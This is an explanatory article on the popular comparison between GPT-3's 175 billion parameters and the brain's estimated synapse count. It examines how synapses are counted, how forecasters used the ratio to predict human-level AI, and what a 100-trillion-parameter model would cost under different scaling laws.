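# GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and the brain's 100 trillion synapses: a comparison used to forecast AI

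## What is being compared, and where does the figure of a thousandth come from?

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in May 2020, is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it writes. Synapses are the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals to one another, and magazines usually say the human brain has about 100 trillion of them, as Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) does. Dividing 175 billion by 100 trillion gives about 1/571, which people commonly round to a thousandth.

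Soon after GPT-3 appeared, many people began to treat that fraction as a measure of how far AI had come. A network with a thousandth as many connections as the brain could already write short news articles that readers had trouble telling from human work, and the largest language models had grown more than a hundredfold in little over a year. They reasoned that one or two more jumps of that size would produce a network as large as the brain, and perhaps as capable. The 175 billion is known because engineers chose it, but the 100 trillion is an estimate, and a less precise one than its popularity suggests.

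### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

An artificial neural network consists of many small units that each compute a sum. For example, a unit might receive the numbers 2, 1 and 3 and have a weight for each, say 0.5, −1 and 0.2. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, which gives 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6. Then it adds a constant called the bias, say 0.1, to get 0.7. The unit applies a fixed rule to this sum to produce its output. A common rule keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The three weights and the bias are the unit's four parameters. If two such units receive the same three inputs and send their outputs to a third unit, the network has 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion, in a more elaborate arrangement.

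Training sets the values of these parameters, which start out random. The network makes a prediction, and the training program compares it with the right answer, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the error, and moves each one a little in that direction. It repeats this cycle an enormous number of times. GPT-3 always predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, so any text supplies the right answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that it was trained on 300 billion tokens drawn from web pages, books and Wikipedia.

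Computing work is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines a FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on a pair of numbers; FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The three-input unit above needs six FLOP, three multiplications and three additions. As a rule of thumb, a network uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token it reads. Computing the corrections during training takes about four more, for a total of six. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the published figure of 3.14 × 10²³. The FLOP count therefore depends on both the network's size, which the parameter count measures, and the amount of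 text that passes through it.

Parameter count became the headline number because size was what had changed between models. Brown and colleagues list the leading language models of the preceding two years at 100 million, 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 was about ten times as large as the last of these and 1,750 times as large as the first. They also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens, and on most tasks the scores rose fairly smoothly with size. Anyone who read those results in 2020 could reasonably ask how a model 571 times larger than GPT-3, with 100 trillion parameters, would perform.

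### Synapses and how people count them

A neuron, or nerve cell, sends a brief electrical spike down a long fibre, the axon, whose branches end close to other neurons at junctions called synapses. At each synapse, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and bind to the next cell, raising or lowering its voltage. If these effects together push the voltage past a threshold, that cell fires a spike of its own. Carlsmith notes that researchers often summarise the expected effect of one spike through one synapse as a single number, the synaptic weight, and that this weight changes with the activity of the two cells.

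The comparison is appealing because in both systems each unit combines many inputs, each scaled by a weight, and learning consists largely of changing the weights. The brain also has signalling that this picture omits, such as direct electrical contacts between neurons and chemicals that diffuse to whole groups of cells.

Counting synapses usually starts with counting neurons, and for decades the standard figure was 100 billion neurons, which nobody had measured. The modern method dissolves brain tissue in detergent, leaving an even suspension of cell nuclei. Researchers stain the nuclei, count a sample under a microscope, and find the share that carries a protein specific to neurons. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes this procedure for eight carnivore species. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo and colleagues used it on the brains of four men and found an average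 of 86 billion neurons.

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from only four brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reconstructed the individual counts, which run from 79 to 95 billion, and calculated that the true average for men could lie anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other study he found, of five elderly women, gave an average of 67 billion, with a range for the true average of 61 to 73 billion. The two ranges barely touch, and Goriely concludes that nobody knows the number. Roberto Lent, whose laboratory produced the lower figure, still defended 86 billion in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). According to *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), a post on the blog Darwinian Conservatism, Christopher von Bartheld, another specialist in cell counting, answered that brains differ and that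 rough estimates are still worth having.

This dispute has little effect on the comparison with GPT-3, because 67 and 86 billion differ by a factor of only 1.3. The location of the neurons matters much more. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, only about 16 billion of the 86 billion, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Most of the others are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, each with only a handful of synapses.

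Synapses do not survive the detergent, so researchers have to count them in intact tissue with an electron microscope. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports the most careful count of this kind. The team divided the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cerebral cortex, into four regions and estimated the volume of each. They then took small blocks of tissue at random, stained them to make the synapses visible, and counted the synapses in a known volume. Multiplying density by volume gave an average of 164 trillion synapses for five young men, with a spread between brains of about 17%. To check whether synapses vanish between death and preservation, the team left the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs for two days and found a 3.9% drop in density, too small to distinguish from chance. A later summary, *Aging and the human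 neocortex* (2003), rounds the total to 150 trillion.

Another commonly repeated calculation multiplies 20 billion neocortical neurons by 7,000 synapses each, which gives 140 trillion. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in a Harvard database of biological quantities, traces it to a 2005 journal article by David Drachman, who relied on the 2003 summary. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the 7,000 looks like the total divided by the number of neurons. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, a 2024 paper on the storage needed to map every synapse, halves the product on the ground that each synapse belongs to two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. Halving is right if the per-neuron figure includes both incoming and outgoing connections, but wrong if the figure is the total divided by the number of neurons.

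Recent work has measured synapse density in more detail, but the total is still uncertain. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) mapped one cubic millimetre of human cortex and found about 150 million synapses. The cortex's grey matter, where its synapses are, fills roughly half a litre, or 500,000 cubic millimetres. If all of it had as many synapses per cubic millimetre as this sample, it would hold about 75 trillion, less than half the 2001 count.

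Other teams find far more synapses per unit of volume. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*, a 2025 study of a region involved in memory, reports 1,345 synapses in 2,585 cubic micrometres of the outermost layer. That is 520 million per cubic millimetre, or 260 trillion across half a litre. *Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain*, a 2026 study, gives 330 to 470 million per cubic millimetre for some of its subjects. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, a 2024 paper describing a computer simulation, assumes 660 million everywhere.

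Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. The 2025 researchers counted synapses only in the tissue between cell bodies and blood vessels, which raises the density. Shapson-Coe and colleagues included the cell bodies and vessels in their volume and used software to identify the synapses. Their sample also came from a single patient with epilepsy. Estimating a total for the cortex from any of these densities requires assuming that other regions resemble the one sampled.

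### From the cortex to the whole brain

Nobody has counted the synapses of a whole human brain. Researchers have done so for the fruit fly, whose brain has 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, but the human figure is extrapolated. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* starts from 140 trillion synapses in the neocortex, which takes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only about 44% of its energy. The whole brain has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if they are proportional to volume, and about 2.3 times as many if they are proportional to energy use. This gives a range of 180 to 320 trillion.

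A search for the source of the often-quoted range of 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses led to a website that gave no citation. A related figure of 700 trillion is probably a mistake. It comes from multiplying 7,000 synapses per neuron, an average for the neocortex, by 100 billion neurons, the old total for the whole brain. This credits the cerebellum's granule cells with thousands of synapses that they do not have. In AI forecasting, the blog post *Moore’s Law, but on Spice* (2021) makes the same multiplication and concludes that the brain has 700 trillion parameters.

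Here is what each estimate does to the fraction.

| Basis for the synapse count | Synapses | GPT-3's parameters as a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 cubic-millimetre sample, extended over the cortex | 75 trillion | 1/430 |
| Popular figure for the whole brain | 100 trillion | 1/570 |
| 2001 count, neocortex only | 164 trillion | 1/940 |
| Extrapolation from neocortex to whole brain | 180–320 trillion | 1/1,030 to 1/1,830 |
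| 100 billion neurons × 7,000 | 700 trillion | 1/4,000 |
| Top of the commonly quoted range | 1,000 trillion | 1/5,700 |

"A thousandth" is a round figure within the range given by the commonly quoted numbers, about 1/570 to 1/5,700. It fits the best measurements better than 1/571 does, since the 2001 count gives 1/940 for the neocortex alone. The popular figure of 100 trillion synapses is probably too low for a whole adult brain, though the sparse 2024 sample is a reason for some doubt.

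The tenfold range in estimates of the brain's synapse count affects a forecast less than one might expect when each new model is a hundred times larger than the last. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had 1.5 billion parameters, so GPT-3 was 117 times larger. With steps of that size, 100 trillion parameters would be 1.3 steps beyond GPT-3 and 1,000 trillion would be 1.8 steps beyond it, a difference of half a step.

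### The argument in four steps

Written out, the reasoning that people built on the fraction goes like this:

1. A parameter in a neural network does the job of a synapse in a brain.
2. A network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses can match the brain.
3. The remaining increases in size will soon be affordable.
4. So human-level AI is near.

People who reasoned this way often hedged. Lex Fridman, an AI researcher and podcast host, made the comparison in a 2020 video, *GPT-3 vs Human Brain*, and put the cost of training a 100-trillion-parameter model at $2.6 billion and falling. He called synapses only the "loose inspiration" for parameters and said that imitating the brain might take a much larger network. *Moore's Law, but on Spice* calls equating one parameter with one synapse a big "if", and its writer admits to having no idea how many parameters equal one synapse.

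The number of parameters equivalent to one synapse matters as much as the number of synapses. If one synapse is equivalent to ten parameters, the target rises from 100 trillion parameters to 1,000 trillion, as it would if the brain had ten times as many synapses. If one parameter is equivalent to ten synapses, 10 trillion would be enough. Electron microscopy can improve estimates of the synapse count but can't determine how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to.

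Knowing exactly how many parameters match one synapse would not show that a network equal in size to the brain would perform as well. A brain's abilities depend on how its synapses are arranged and what they have learned, so the network would still need a suitable design and suitable training. Carlsmith likewise argues that a computer fast enough to do what the brain does is of little use without the right software, which may be very hard to create. Large networks could also reach human-level results in a way that has nothing to do with synapses.

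## Who argued from the comparison, and what did they conclude?

The idea that a machine must approach the brain's size before it can match the brain is decades older than GPT-3. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out a version of it in the 1970s, and OpenAI's leaders held another before they built GPT-3. After 2020, several people estimated when models would reach the brain's size by dividing 100 trillion by 175 billion and guessing a growth rate.

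### Moravec's hardware forecasts

Moravec compared speeds first. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his 2004 account of how his estimates changed, he recalls counting the switching operations in a brain and getting about a trillion per second. AI researchers at the time had computers that ran a million instructions per second, and the estimate struck people as horribly pessimistic. He wrote it up in 1974 and noted that a million of Intel's new single-chip computers would reach that speed if anyone could connect them.

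By 1998 Moravec had a better method, which he set out in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998). It starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina handles about ten images a second, each of about a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections ten times a second would take 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have this power in the 2020s.

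The weak point in Moravec's estimate is the multiplier, which scales from the retina to the brain by volume. His own figures give the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. Scaling by neurons instead would give 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his answer and the same as his 1974 estimate. He reported that computing power had come to double every year, so scaling by neurons would move his forecast about seven years earlier.

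Moravec used the number of synapses to check his estimate of the brain's speed against its memory. He thought the brain stores most of what it knows in its synapses, and he assumed that each one holds a byte, so 100 trillion synapses would hold 100 million megabytes. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, and the brain, at 100 million of each, seemed to follow the same rule. The agreement is looser than it looks, because Moravec picked the byte as a convenient round value. He was using the same 100 trillion figure as the GPT-3 comparison, for much the same purpose, 22 years earlier.

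Moravec wrote that people might program a 100-million-MIPS computer to think like a human. He thought nobody could succeed without the hardware, but that hardware alone would not produce a mind. He blamed the lack of hardware for AI's long record of disappointment. From 1960 to 1990, AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS, which he equated with the brainpower of an insect (Moravec 1998, *Power and Presence*). Supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available.

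The futurist Ray Kurzweil became the best known of those who drew bolder conclusions from estimates of this type. In a critique of Kurzweil's dates, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) objected that such estimates leave out most of what neurons do. He argued that neurons learn even when they do not fire, because their proteins also process information, and he thought such details raised the brain's computational complexity by several orders of magnitude.

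### Neuron counts in a textbook

The field's standard textbook, *Deep Learning* (2016) by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, compared artificial networks with animals. A March 2015 draft charts twenty networks, from the perceptron of 1958 to an image classifier of 2014, on a scale marked with eight living things from sponge to human. The networks had doubled in size about every 2.4 years. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville extended this trend and concluded that artificial networks would not have as many neurons as a human brain until 2056, unless new technology allowed faster growth.

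They counted neurons, while the GPT-3 comparison counts connections, which grow faster as layers widen. If every unit in a layer of 1,000 connects to every unit in the next layer of 1,000, there are a million connections between them. Doubling the size of both layers doubles the neurons and quadruples the connections. A forecast based on neurons will therefore tend to give a later date for networks reaching brain size than one based on connections.

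A second chart in the draft shows that some artificial networks already had almost as many connections per neuron as a cat, and that the human figure was not much higher. The writers treated the brain as only a rough comparison. They warned that a real neuron probably computes something more complicated than an artificial one, which would make the real gap between artificial networks and brains wider than the chart suggests. They also wrote that knowledge of the brain gives little specific guidance for improving deep learning.

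Some comparisons match parameters to neurons instead of synapses. *Foundations of Computational Agents*, another AI textbook, observes that large networks in 2022 had about 100 billion parameters, approximately the number of neurons in the human brain. By that measure GPT-3 had already passed the brain, with twice as many parameters as the brain has neurons. But a neuron has thousands of synapses, and the textbook adds that neurons are much more complicated than artificial units.

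### OpenAI's hypothesis in 2019

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) described the purpose as building artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In The Irish Times' *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain*, a Financial Times report, OpenAI's chairman, Greg Brockman, says the company was testing an old hypothesis that people can train "a neural network close to the size of the human brain" to be an AGI. He estimated that a network that big was about five orders of magnitude away.

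The article interprets this as a computer 100,000 times more powerful than those of the day. Brockman may have been thinking of parameters. OpenAI's largest language model at the time, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, and 100,000 times that is 150 trillion, which researchers often give as the number of synapses in the neocortex. If that is how he reached his number, GPT-3 covered two of the five orders of magnitude within a year.

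This version of the argument gives brain size the most weight, since it treats a suitably trained network of the right size as enough. Brockman called it a hypothesis and said the upside would be remarkable "if" it was true, but his company had raised a billion dollars to test it. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told the same reporters that AGI would not be "a single box" and that any group with only one view of how thinking works would fail. MIT Technology Review called the investment a risky bet because nobody could guarantee that more computing power would solve the problem.

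### Brain-sized models after GPT-3

In his video *GPT-3 vs Human Brain*, Lex Fridman estimated the price of a model with 100 trillion parameters, which he called GPT-4HB, and expected that price to fall to GPT-3's level by 2032. He thought it "very possible" that 100 trillion parameters would bring "some magical performance", but he did not say that the model would equal a person. He also pointed out that performance improves with size along a power law, so each further gain takes a larger increase than the last. The real GPT-4 was later rumoured to have the same number of parameters.

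David Shapiro went further in February 2021 with *Moore's Law, but on Spice*, in which he estimated when networks would reach 700 trillion parameters. He began with Google's Switch Transformer, which had appeared the month before with 1.6 trillion. He thought recent growth was too fast to last, so he assumed that the largest network would only double in size each year. That gives 102 trillion parameters in 2027 and 819 trillion in 2030. With a fourfold increase each year, networks would pass 700 trillion in 2026.

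Shapiro admitted that his number of parameters per synapse might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but argued that this hardly mattered. His arithmetic was right, since at one doubling a year a tenfold error shifts the forecast by a little over three years. The growth rate and the starting point matter more. The Switch Transformer's 1.6 trillion parameters are not comparable with GPT-3's 175 billion, because the Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, while GPT-3 uses all of them. If parameter counts doubled yearly from GPT-3's in 2020, they would reach 700 trillion in 2032.

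He was less certain about intelligence than about his dates. He wrote of human-level intelligence by 2030 and "a digital human brain" on every laptop by 2050, but he doubted that the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, would be the basis of real cognition. He thought it lacked a working memory between conversations and could not reflect on its own reasoning or keep track of a goal. He expected human-level systems to come partly from combining specially trained networks. His forecast used the most literal count of the group, but even he did not treat 700 trillion parameters as sufficient.

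### Hinton's joke

Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural-network research, reacted to GPT-3 with a remark that people sometimes mistake for an estimate of the brain's size. He wrote that anyone who extrapolated the model's performance would find that the answer to life, the universe and everything is "just 4.398 trillion parameters."

Hinton's figure of 4.398 trillion parameters is a joke about Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer works for millions of years on the question of life, the universe and everything and answers 42. Two to the 42nd power is 4,398,046,511,104, and computer scientists use powers of two every day. The number is less than a twentieth of the popular figure of 100 trillion synapses. A model of that size would be about 25 times as large as GPT-3, but his remark doesn't link the number to human ability.

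### What Gwern argued

The joke spread partly through *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a long 2020 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, which uses it as a section heading. The essay made the most influential early case that making models like GPT-3 larger might lead to human-level AI. It argues from how GPT-3's errors fell as it grew, how little it cost, and Moravec's old forecasts, not from a comparison of parameters with synapses.

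The errors come first. Researchers score a language model by its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Gwern had expected the gains from size to be fading by about 100 billion parameters. Instead GPT-3 landed on the curve that smaller models had traced, and the curve showed no sign of bending. The formula that Brown and colleagues fitted to it is

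loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. With a thousand times as much compute the formula gives 1.24.

Gwern argued that a lower loss should mean more intelligence because text records what people know and how they reason, so a program that predicts text well enough has to reproduce both. Early in training, a model learns spelling and common words, which lowers the loss quickly. The rest is harder to learn and lowers the loss only slightly. In his example, Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that always picks the right pronoun beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the difference. He reasoned that if such small reductions in loss can reflect so much ability, a model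 that closed the remaining gap with human prediction could gain common sense, logic and an understanding of other people's motives.

He also gave reasons to doubt this. The necessary text might not exist, or following the curve might take an impossible amount of compute. In an imaginary dialogue, he asked himself what abilities a further 30% drop in loss would bring, and answered that he did not know and that, to his knowledge, nobody else did. In December 2020 he added that almost no researcher had been willing to predict what models with 1, 10 or 100 trillion parameters could do.

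Gwern estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train and thought that models with trillions of parameters could be trained for $10 million to $100 million, small sums next to the budgets of large scientific projects. He thought the obstacle was that OpenAI's richer competitors, unlike OpenAI, did not believe in scaling.

Gwern took his timing from Moravec, whose curves put affordable machines at the level of simple animals in the 2010s and the first systems approaching humans in the 2020s. He thought these forecasts were holding up, and in line with them he called current deep-learning systems "insect-brain-sized". A synapse count would not support that description, since GPT-3 has 3,500 times as many parameters as the fruit fly's brain has connections (50 million). The essay does mention the human brain, but as evidence that scaling works in nature, because it looks much like an enlarged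 primate brain.

Gwern calculated how much more compute human-level prediction might take, and the result is far larger than the synapse ratio. He guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's, which puts the human level at 0.86. Because the exponent in the formula is so small, he found that halving the loss would take 2.2 million times as much compute. He called the extrapolation irresponsible, but he also worked out two dates from it. If the compute in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, they would reach this level in 2027, though he said most people expected that pace to break down. At 2020 prices the training would cost around $10 trillion, and if costs halved every 16 months, it would cost about $1 billion by 2038.

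By the same formula, Fridman's 100-trillion-parameter model, trained on as much text as GPT-3, would take 571 times GPT-3's compute and reach a loss of 1.28. That is about halfway from GPT-3 to Gwern's human level, and covering the rest would take nearly 4,000 times as much compute again. On these numbers, a model could match the brain's size and still predict text less well than a person. The human level is itself a guess, however, and a small error in it greatly changes the required compute. If people's loss were 1.0 instead of 0.86, about 95,000 times GPT-3's compute would be enough.

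### The same ratio, used for longer timelines

These writers' arguments depend on the comparison in different ways. Brockman's hypothesis fails if a well-trained network the size of the brain falls short of human ability. Moravec and *Deep Learning* used the brain as a rough guide to scale, and a guide that is wrong by a factor of ten can still be useful when computers improve as quickly as they did. Fridman mainly used the ratio to show how much room models had to grow, which requires only that larger models keep getting better, not that a parameter resemble a synapse.

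The gap between GPT-3 and the brain was also used to argue that brain-sized models were a long way off. In 2022 a commenter on an AI forum compared GPT-3 with the 150 trillion synapses of the cortex, assumed that each synapse holds about three times as much information as a parameter, and concluded that the brain was some 3,000 times ahead. The commenter then estimated how quickly the gap was closing from the memory of the leading AI chips, which grew from 32 gigabytes in 2017 to 80 in 2022. At that rate the gap would take about 44 years to close, which puts brain-sized capacity in the mid-2060s. New research also suggested that developers should use extra compute to train on more text rather than to add parameters, so the next generation of models might hardly grow at all.

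The calculation has the same structure as Shapiro's but uses a slower growth rate, which accounts for most of the difference between 2030 and the 2060s. Memory per chip is a poor basis for that rate, because developers spread one model over many chips. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, which already requires eleven of the 2017 chips. Another commenter replied that a company might spend 3,000 times as much.

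The longer forecast also assumes, as the optimists did not need to, that a machine must have something like the brain's capacity before it can do what people do. A much smaller network with human-level abilities would refute that assumption without affecting Brockman's hypothesis.

One essayist was still using the comparison in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. The essayist compared an outside estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 with the brain's 100 trillion synapses, a gap of about 55 times, and judged each synapse to be more complex than a parameter. The essayist concluded that the brain could store far more than any existing network, and suspected that current methods lacked something important, such as the human ability to learn from a few examples. But the essayist also noted that language models remember many more facts than any person does, which is hard to reconcile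 with reading the ratio as a measure of knowledge.

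## How much compute, data and money would a 100-trillion-parameter model have taken?

The claim that a brain-sized model was only a few scale-ups away depended on how fast models were growing as well as how much they still had to grow. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a technical overview for the hardware-rental company Lambda, Li repeated an internet forum comment that the brain was three orders of magnitude larger than GPT-3 and that OpenAI had taken only a year and a quarter to enlarge its models by two orders of magnitude. Reaching 100 trillion parameters required another 1.3 steps of the size that led from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which at that pace would have taken until early 2022.

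But OpenAI had not only added parameters. Li estimates that GPT-2's training text came to about 10 billion tokens, while GPT-3 read 300 billion. Training compute depends on both numbers:

C = 6ND,

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model reads. This is the rule of thumb that gave 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3. It leaves out the operations by which the network compares tokens with one another, which Brown and colleagues put at under 10% of the total for models like these. If GPT-2 read its text once, its training took about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the step to GPT-3 multiplied compute by 3,500. (If it read the text several times, the factor is smaller.) Another 1.3 steps like that would take about 50,000 times GPT-3's compute, not 571 times.

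For a brain-sized model, N is fixed at 100 trillion, so the training cost depends only on the amount of training text. Each trillion tokens adds 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or nearly $9 billion at the price per FLOP that Li estimated for GPT-3.

### Training on the same text as GPT-3

The lowest cost estimate assumes that the larger model is trained on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3. Lex Fridman made this assumption in *GPT-3 vs Human Brain*. Compute then grows 571-fold, in proportion to the parameters, to about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the cost rises from $4.6 million to $2.6 billion.

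The $4.6 million is Li's estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips to train GPT-3, not what OpenAI paid. Li divided GPT-3's training compute by the theoretical top speed of one Nvidia V100 chip, 28 trillion FLOP/s, to get 355 years of computing on one chip, then multiplied that time by a rental price of $1.50 an hour.

The largest companies could have afforded a few billion dollars. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), a forum post written two months after GPT-3's release, Jones noted that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment. Jones concluded that they could afford to scale GPT-3 up by 100 to 1,000 times almost immediately, a range that includes Fridman's factor of 571.

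Fridman also expected the price to fall to $325 million in 2024, $40 million in 2028 and $5 million in 2032. He took the rate from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019, or by half about every 16 months. Four years contain three halvings, so Fridman divided the price by eight every four years.

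This misapplies the result. Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation it took to reach a fixed level of performance, and better methods can reduce that by using a smaller network or less training. Those methods do not change the 6ND operations that a network with 100 trillion parameters needs to read 300 billion tokens. Only cheaper hardware lowers the cost of those operations. Hernandez and Brown compared their result with an 11-fold gain in hardware efficiency over the same seven years, and at that rate Fridman's model would still cost about $43 million to train in 2032.

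Fridman's schedule of falling prices applies to matching his model's performance, probably with a network much smaller than the brain. For language models, that price has fallen faster than he assumed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the 8.4-month rate, matching Fridman's model in 2024 would have cost about $50 million, instead of the $325 million on his schedule.

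### The scaling law of 2020

Fridman's model would have had 333 parameters for every token it read, whereas GPT-3 read 1.7 tokens for every parameter and GPT-2 had nearly seven. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had already fitted a formula that shows what this imbalance does to the loss:

loss = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

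The first term inside the brackets shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of training text grows. For GPT-3 the terms are about 78 and 60, which gives a loss of 1.66. With 100 trillion parameters and the same text, the first term drops to 0.7 but the second stays at 60, so the loss falls only to 1.53. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would reach 1.52.

The formula Gwern used gives the same model a loss of 1.28, because it counts only compute and assumes that developers use it efficiently. Using 571 times as much compute only to add parameters is not efficient. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the 2020 study, whose largest models had about 1.5 billion parameters and read at most 23 billion tokens at a time from their dataset.

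Finnveden, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), used the two-part formula to work out how much compute and data larger models would need, as a step towards projecting their test scores. He looked for the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D, that reach a given loss with the least compute, 6ND. He found that D should grow as N^0.74, so compute grows as N^1.74. A model with 175 billion parameters would need 313 billion tokens, close to the number GPT-3 was trained on. A model with 100 trillion parameters would need 34 trillion tokens and about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 65,000 times GPT-3's compute, and would have a predicted loss of 1.02.

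For developers with unlimited text, Kaplan and colleagues had also published a recipe that needs less compute and puts most extra compute into model size. Under that recipe, a 100-trillion-parameter model would take about 6,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. Finnveden rejected it for very large models because, beyond roughly a trillion parameters, it predicts that a model can reach a given loss with less compute than it would take to process the necessary text once. The two fits could not both hold, and Finnveden thought the one that needs less compute would fail.

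### The Chinchilla experiment

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that developers should use far more text than either version of the 2020 law implied. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, to learn how best to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text.

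In their simplest analysis, they fixed a compute budget and compared models of many sizes, with larger models trained on less text. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because very small models lacked capacity and very large ones used up the budget before they had learned much. Across nine budgets, the best model size and the best amount of text both grew roughly as the square root of compute. Size and text should therefore grow in proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. Under the recipe of Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, ten times as much compute would go to a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

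Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule on a large model. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, more than seven times as many, on four of five common-sense tests. This was strong evidence at the time that a model's size was a poor guide to its ability.

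The two studies reached different results partly because of how they trained their models. Training programs usually make large corrections to the parameters at first and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for all their models, and took the results for shorter runs from partway through it. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the shorter runs would have done better with schedules that matched their length. Many of the 2020 models were also very small. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that the 2020 study left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, while the 2022 study counted all parameters.

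By the Chinchilla rule, a model with 100 trillion parameters should be trained on 2,000 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10¹⁴ × 2 × 10¹⁵, or 1.2 × 10³⁰, FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues' projections stop at 10 trillion parameters, which they estimate would need 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Their largest experimental models were over 6,000 times smaller than one with 100 trillion parameters, and they had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla. They also saw signs that the optimal model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets than their rule implies. If so, a model with 100 trillion parameters would be an even less efficient use of money.

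Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* reports that the Chinchilla researchers fitted their formula for the loss poorly, and that several later papers and a popular essay about running out of data relied on it. The projections above for large models come from a different method, reading the best size directly off the training curves.

### Comparing the prices

Pricing all three calculations at Li's rate for GPT-3 gives the following.

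| Assumption about text | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $4.6 million |
| 100 trillion parameters, same text as GPT-3 | 300 billion | 0.003 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | $2.6 billion |
| 100 trillion parameters, 2020 scaling law | 34 trillion | 0.34 | 2 × 10²⁸ | $300 billion |
| 100 trillion parameters, Chinchilla rule | 2,000 trillion | 20 | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | $18 trillion |

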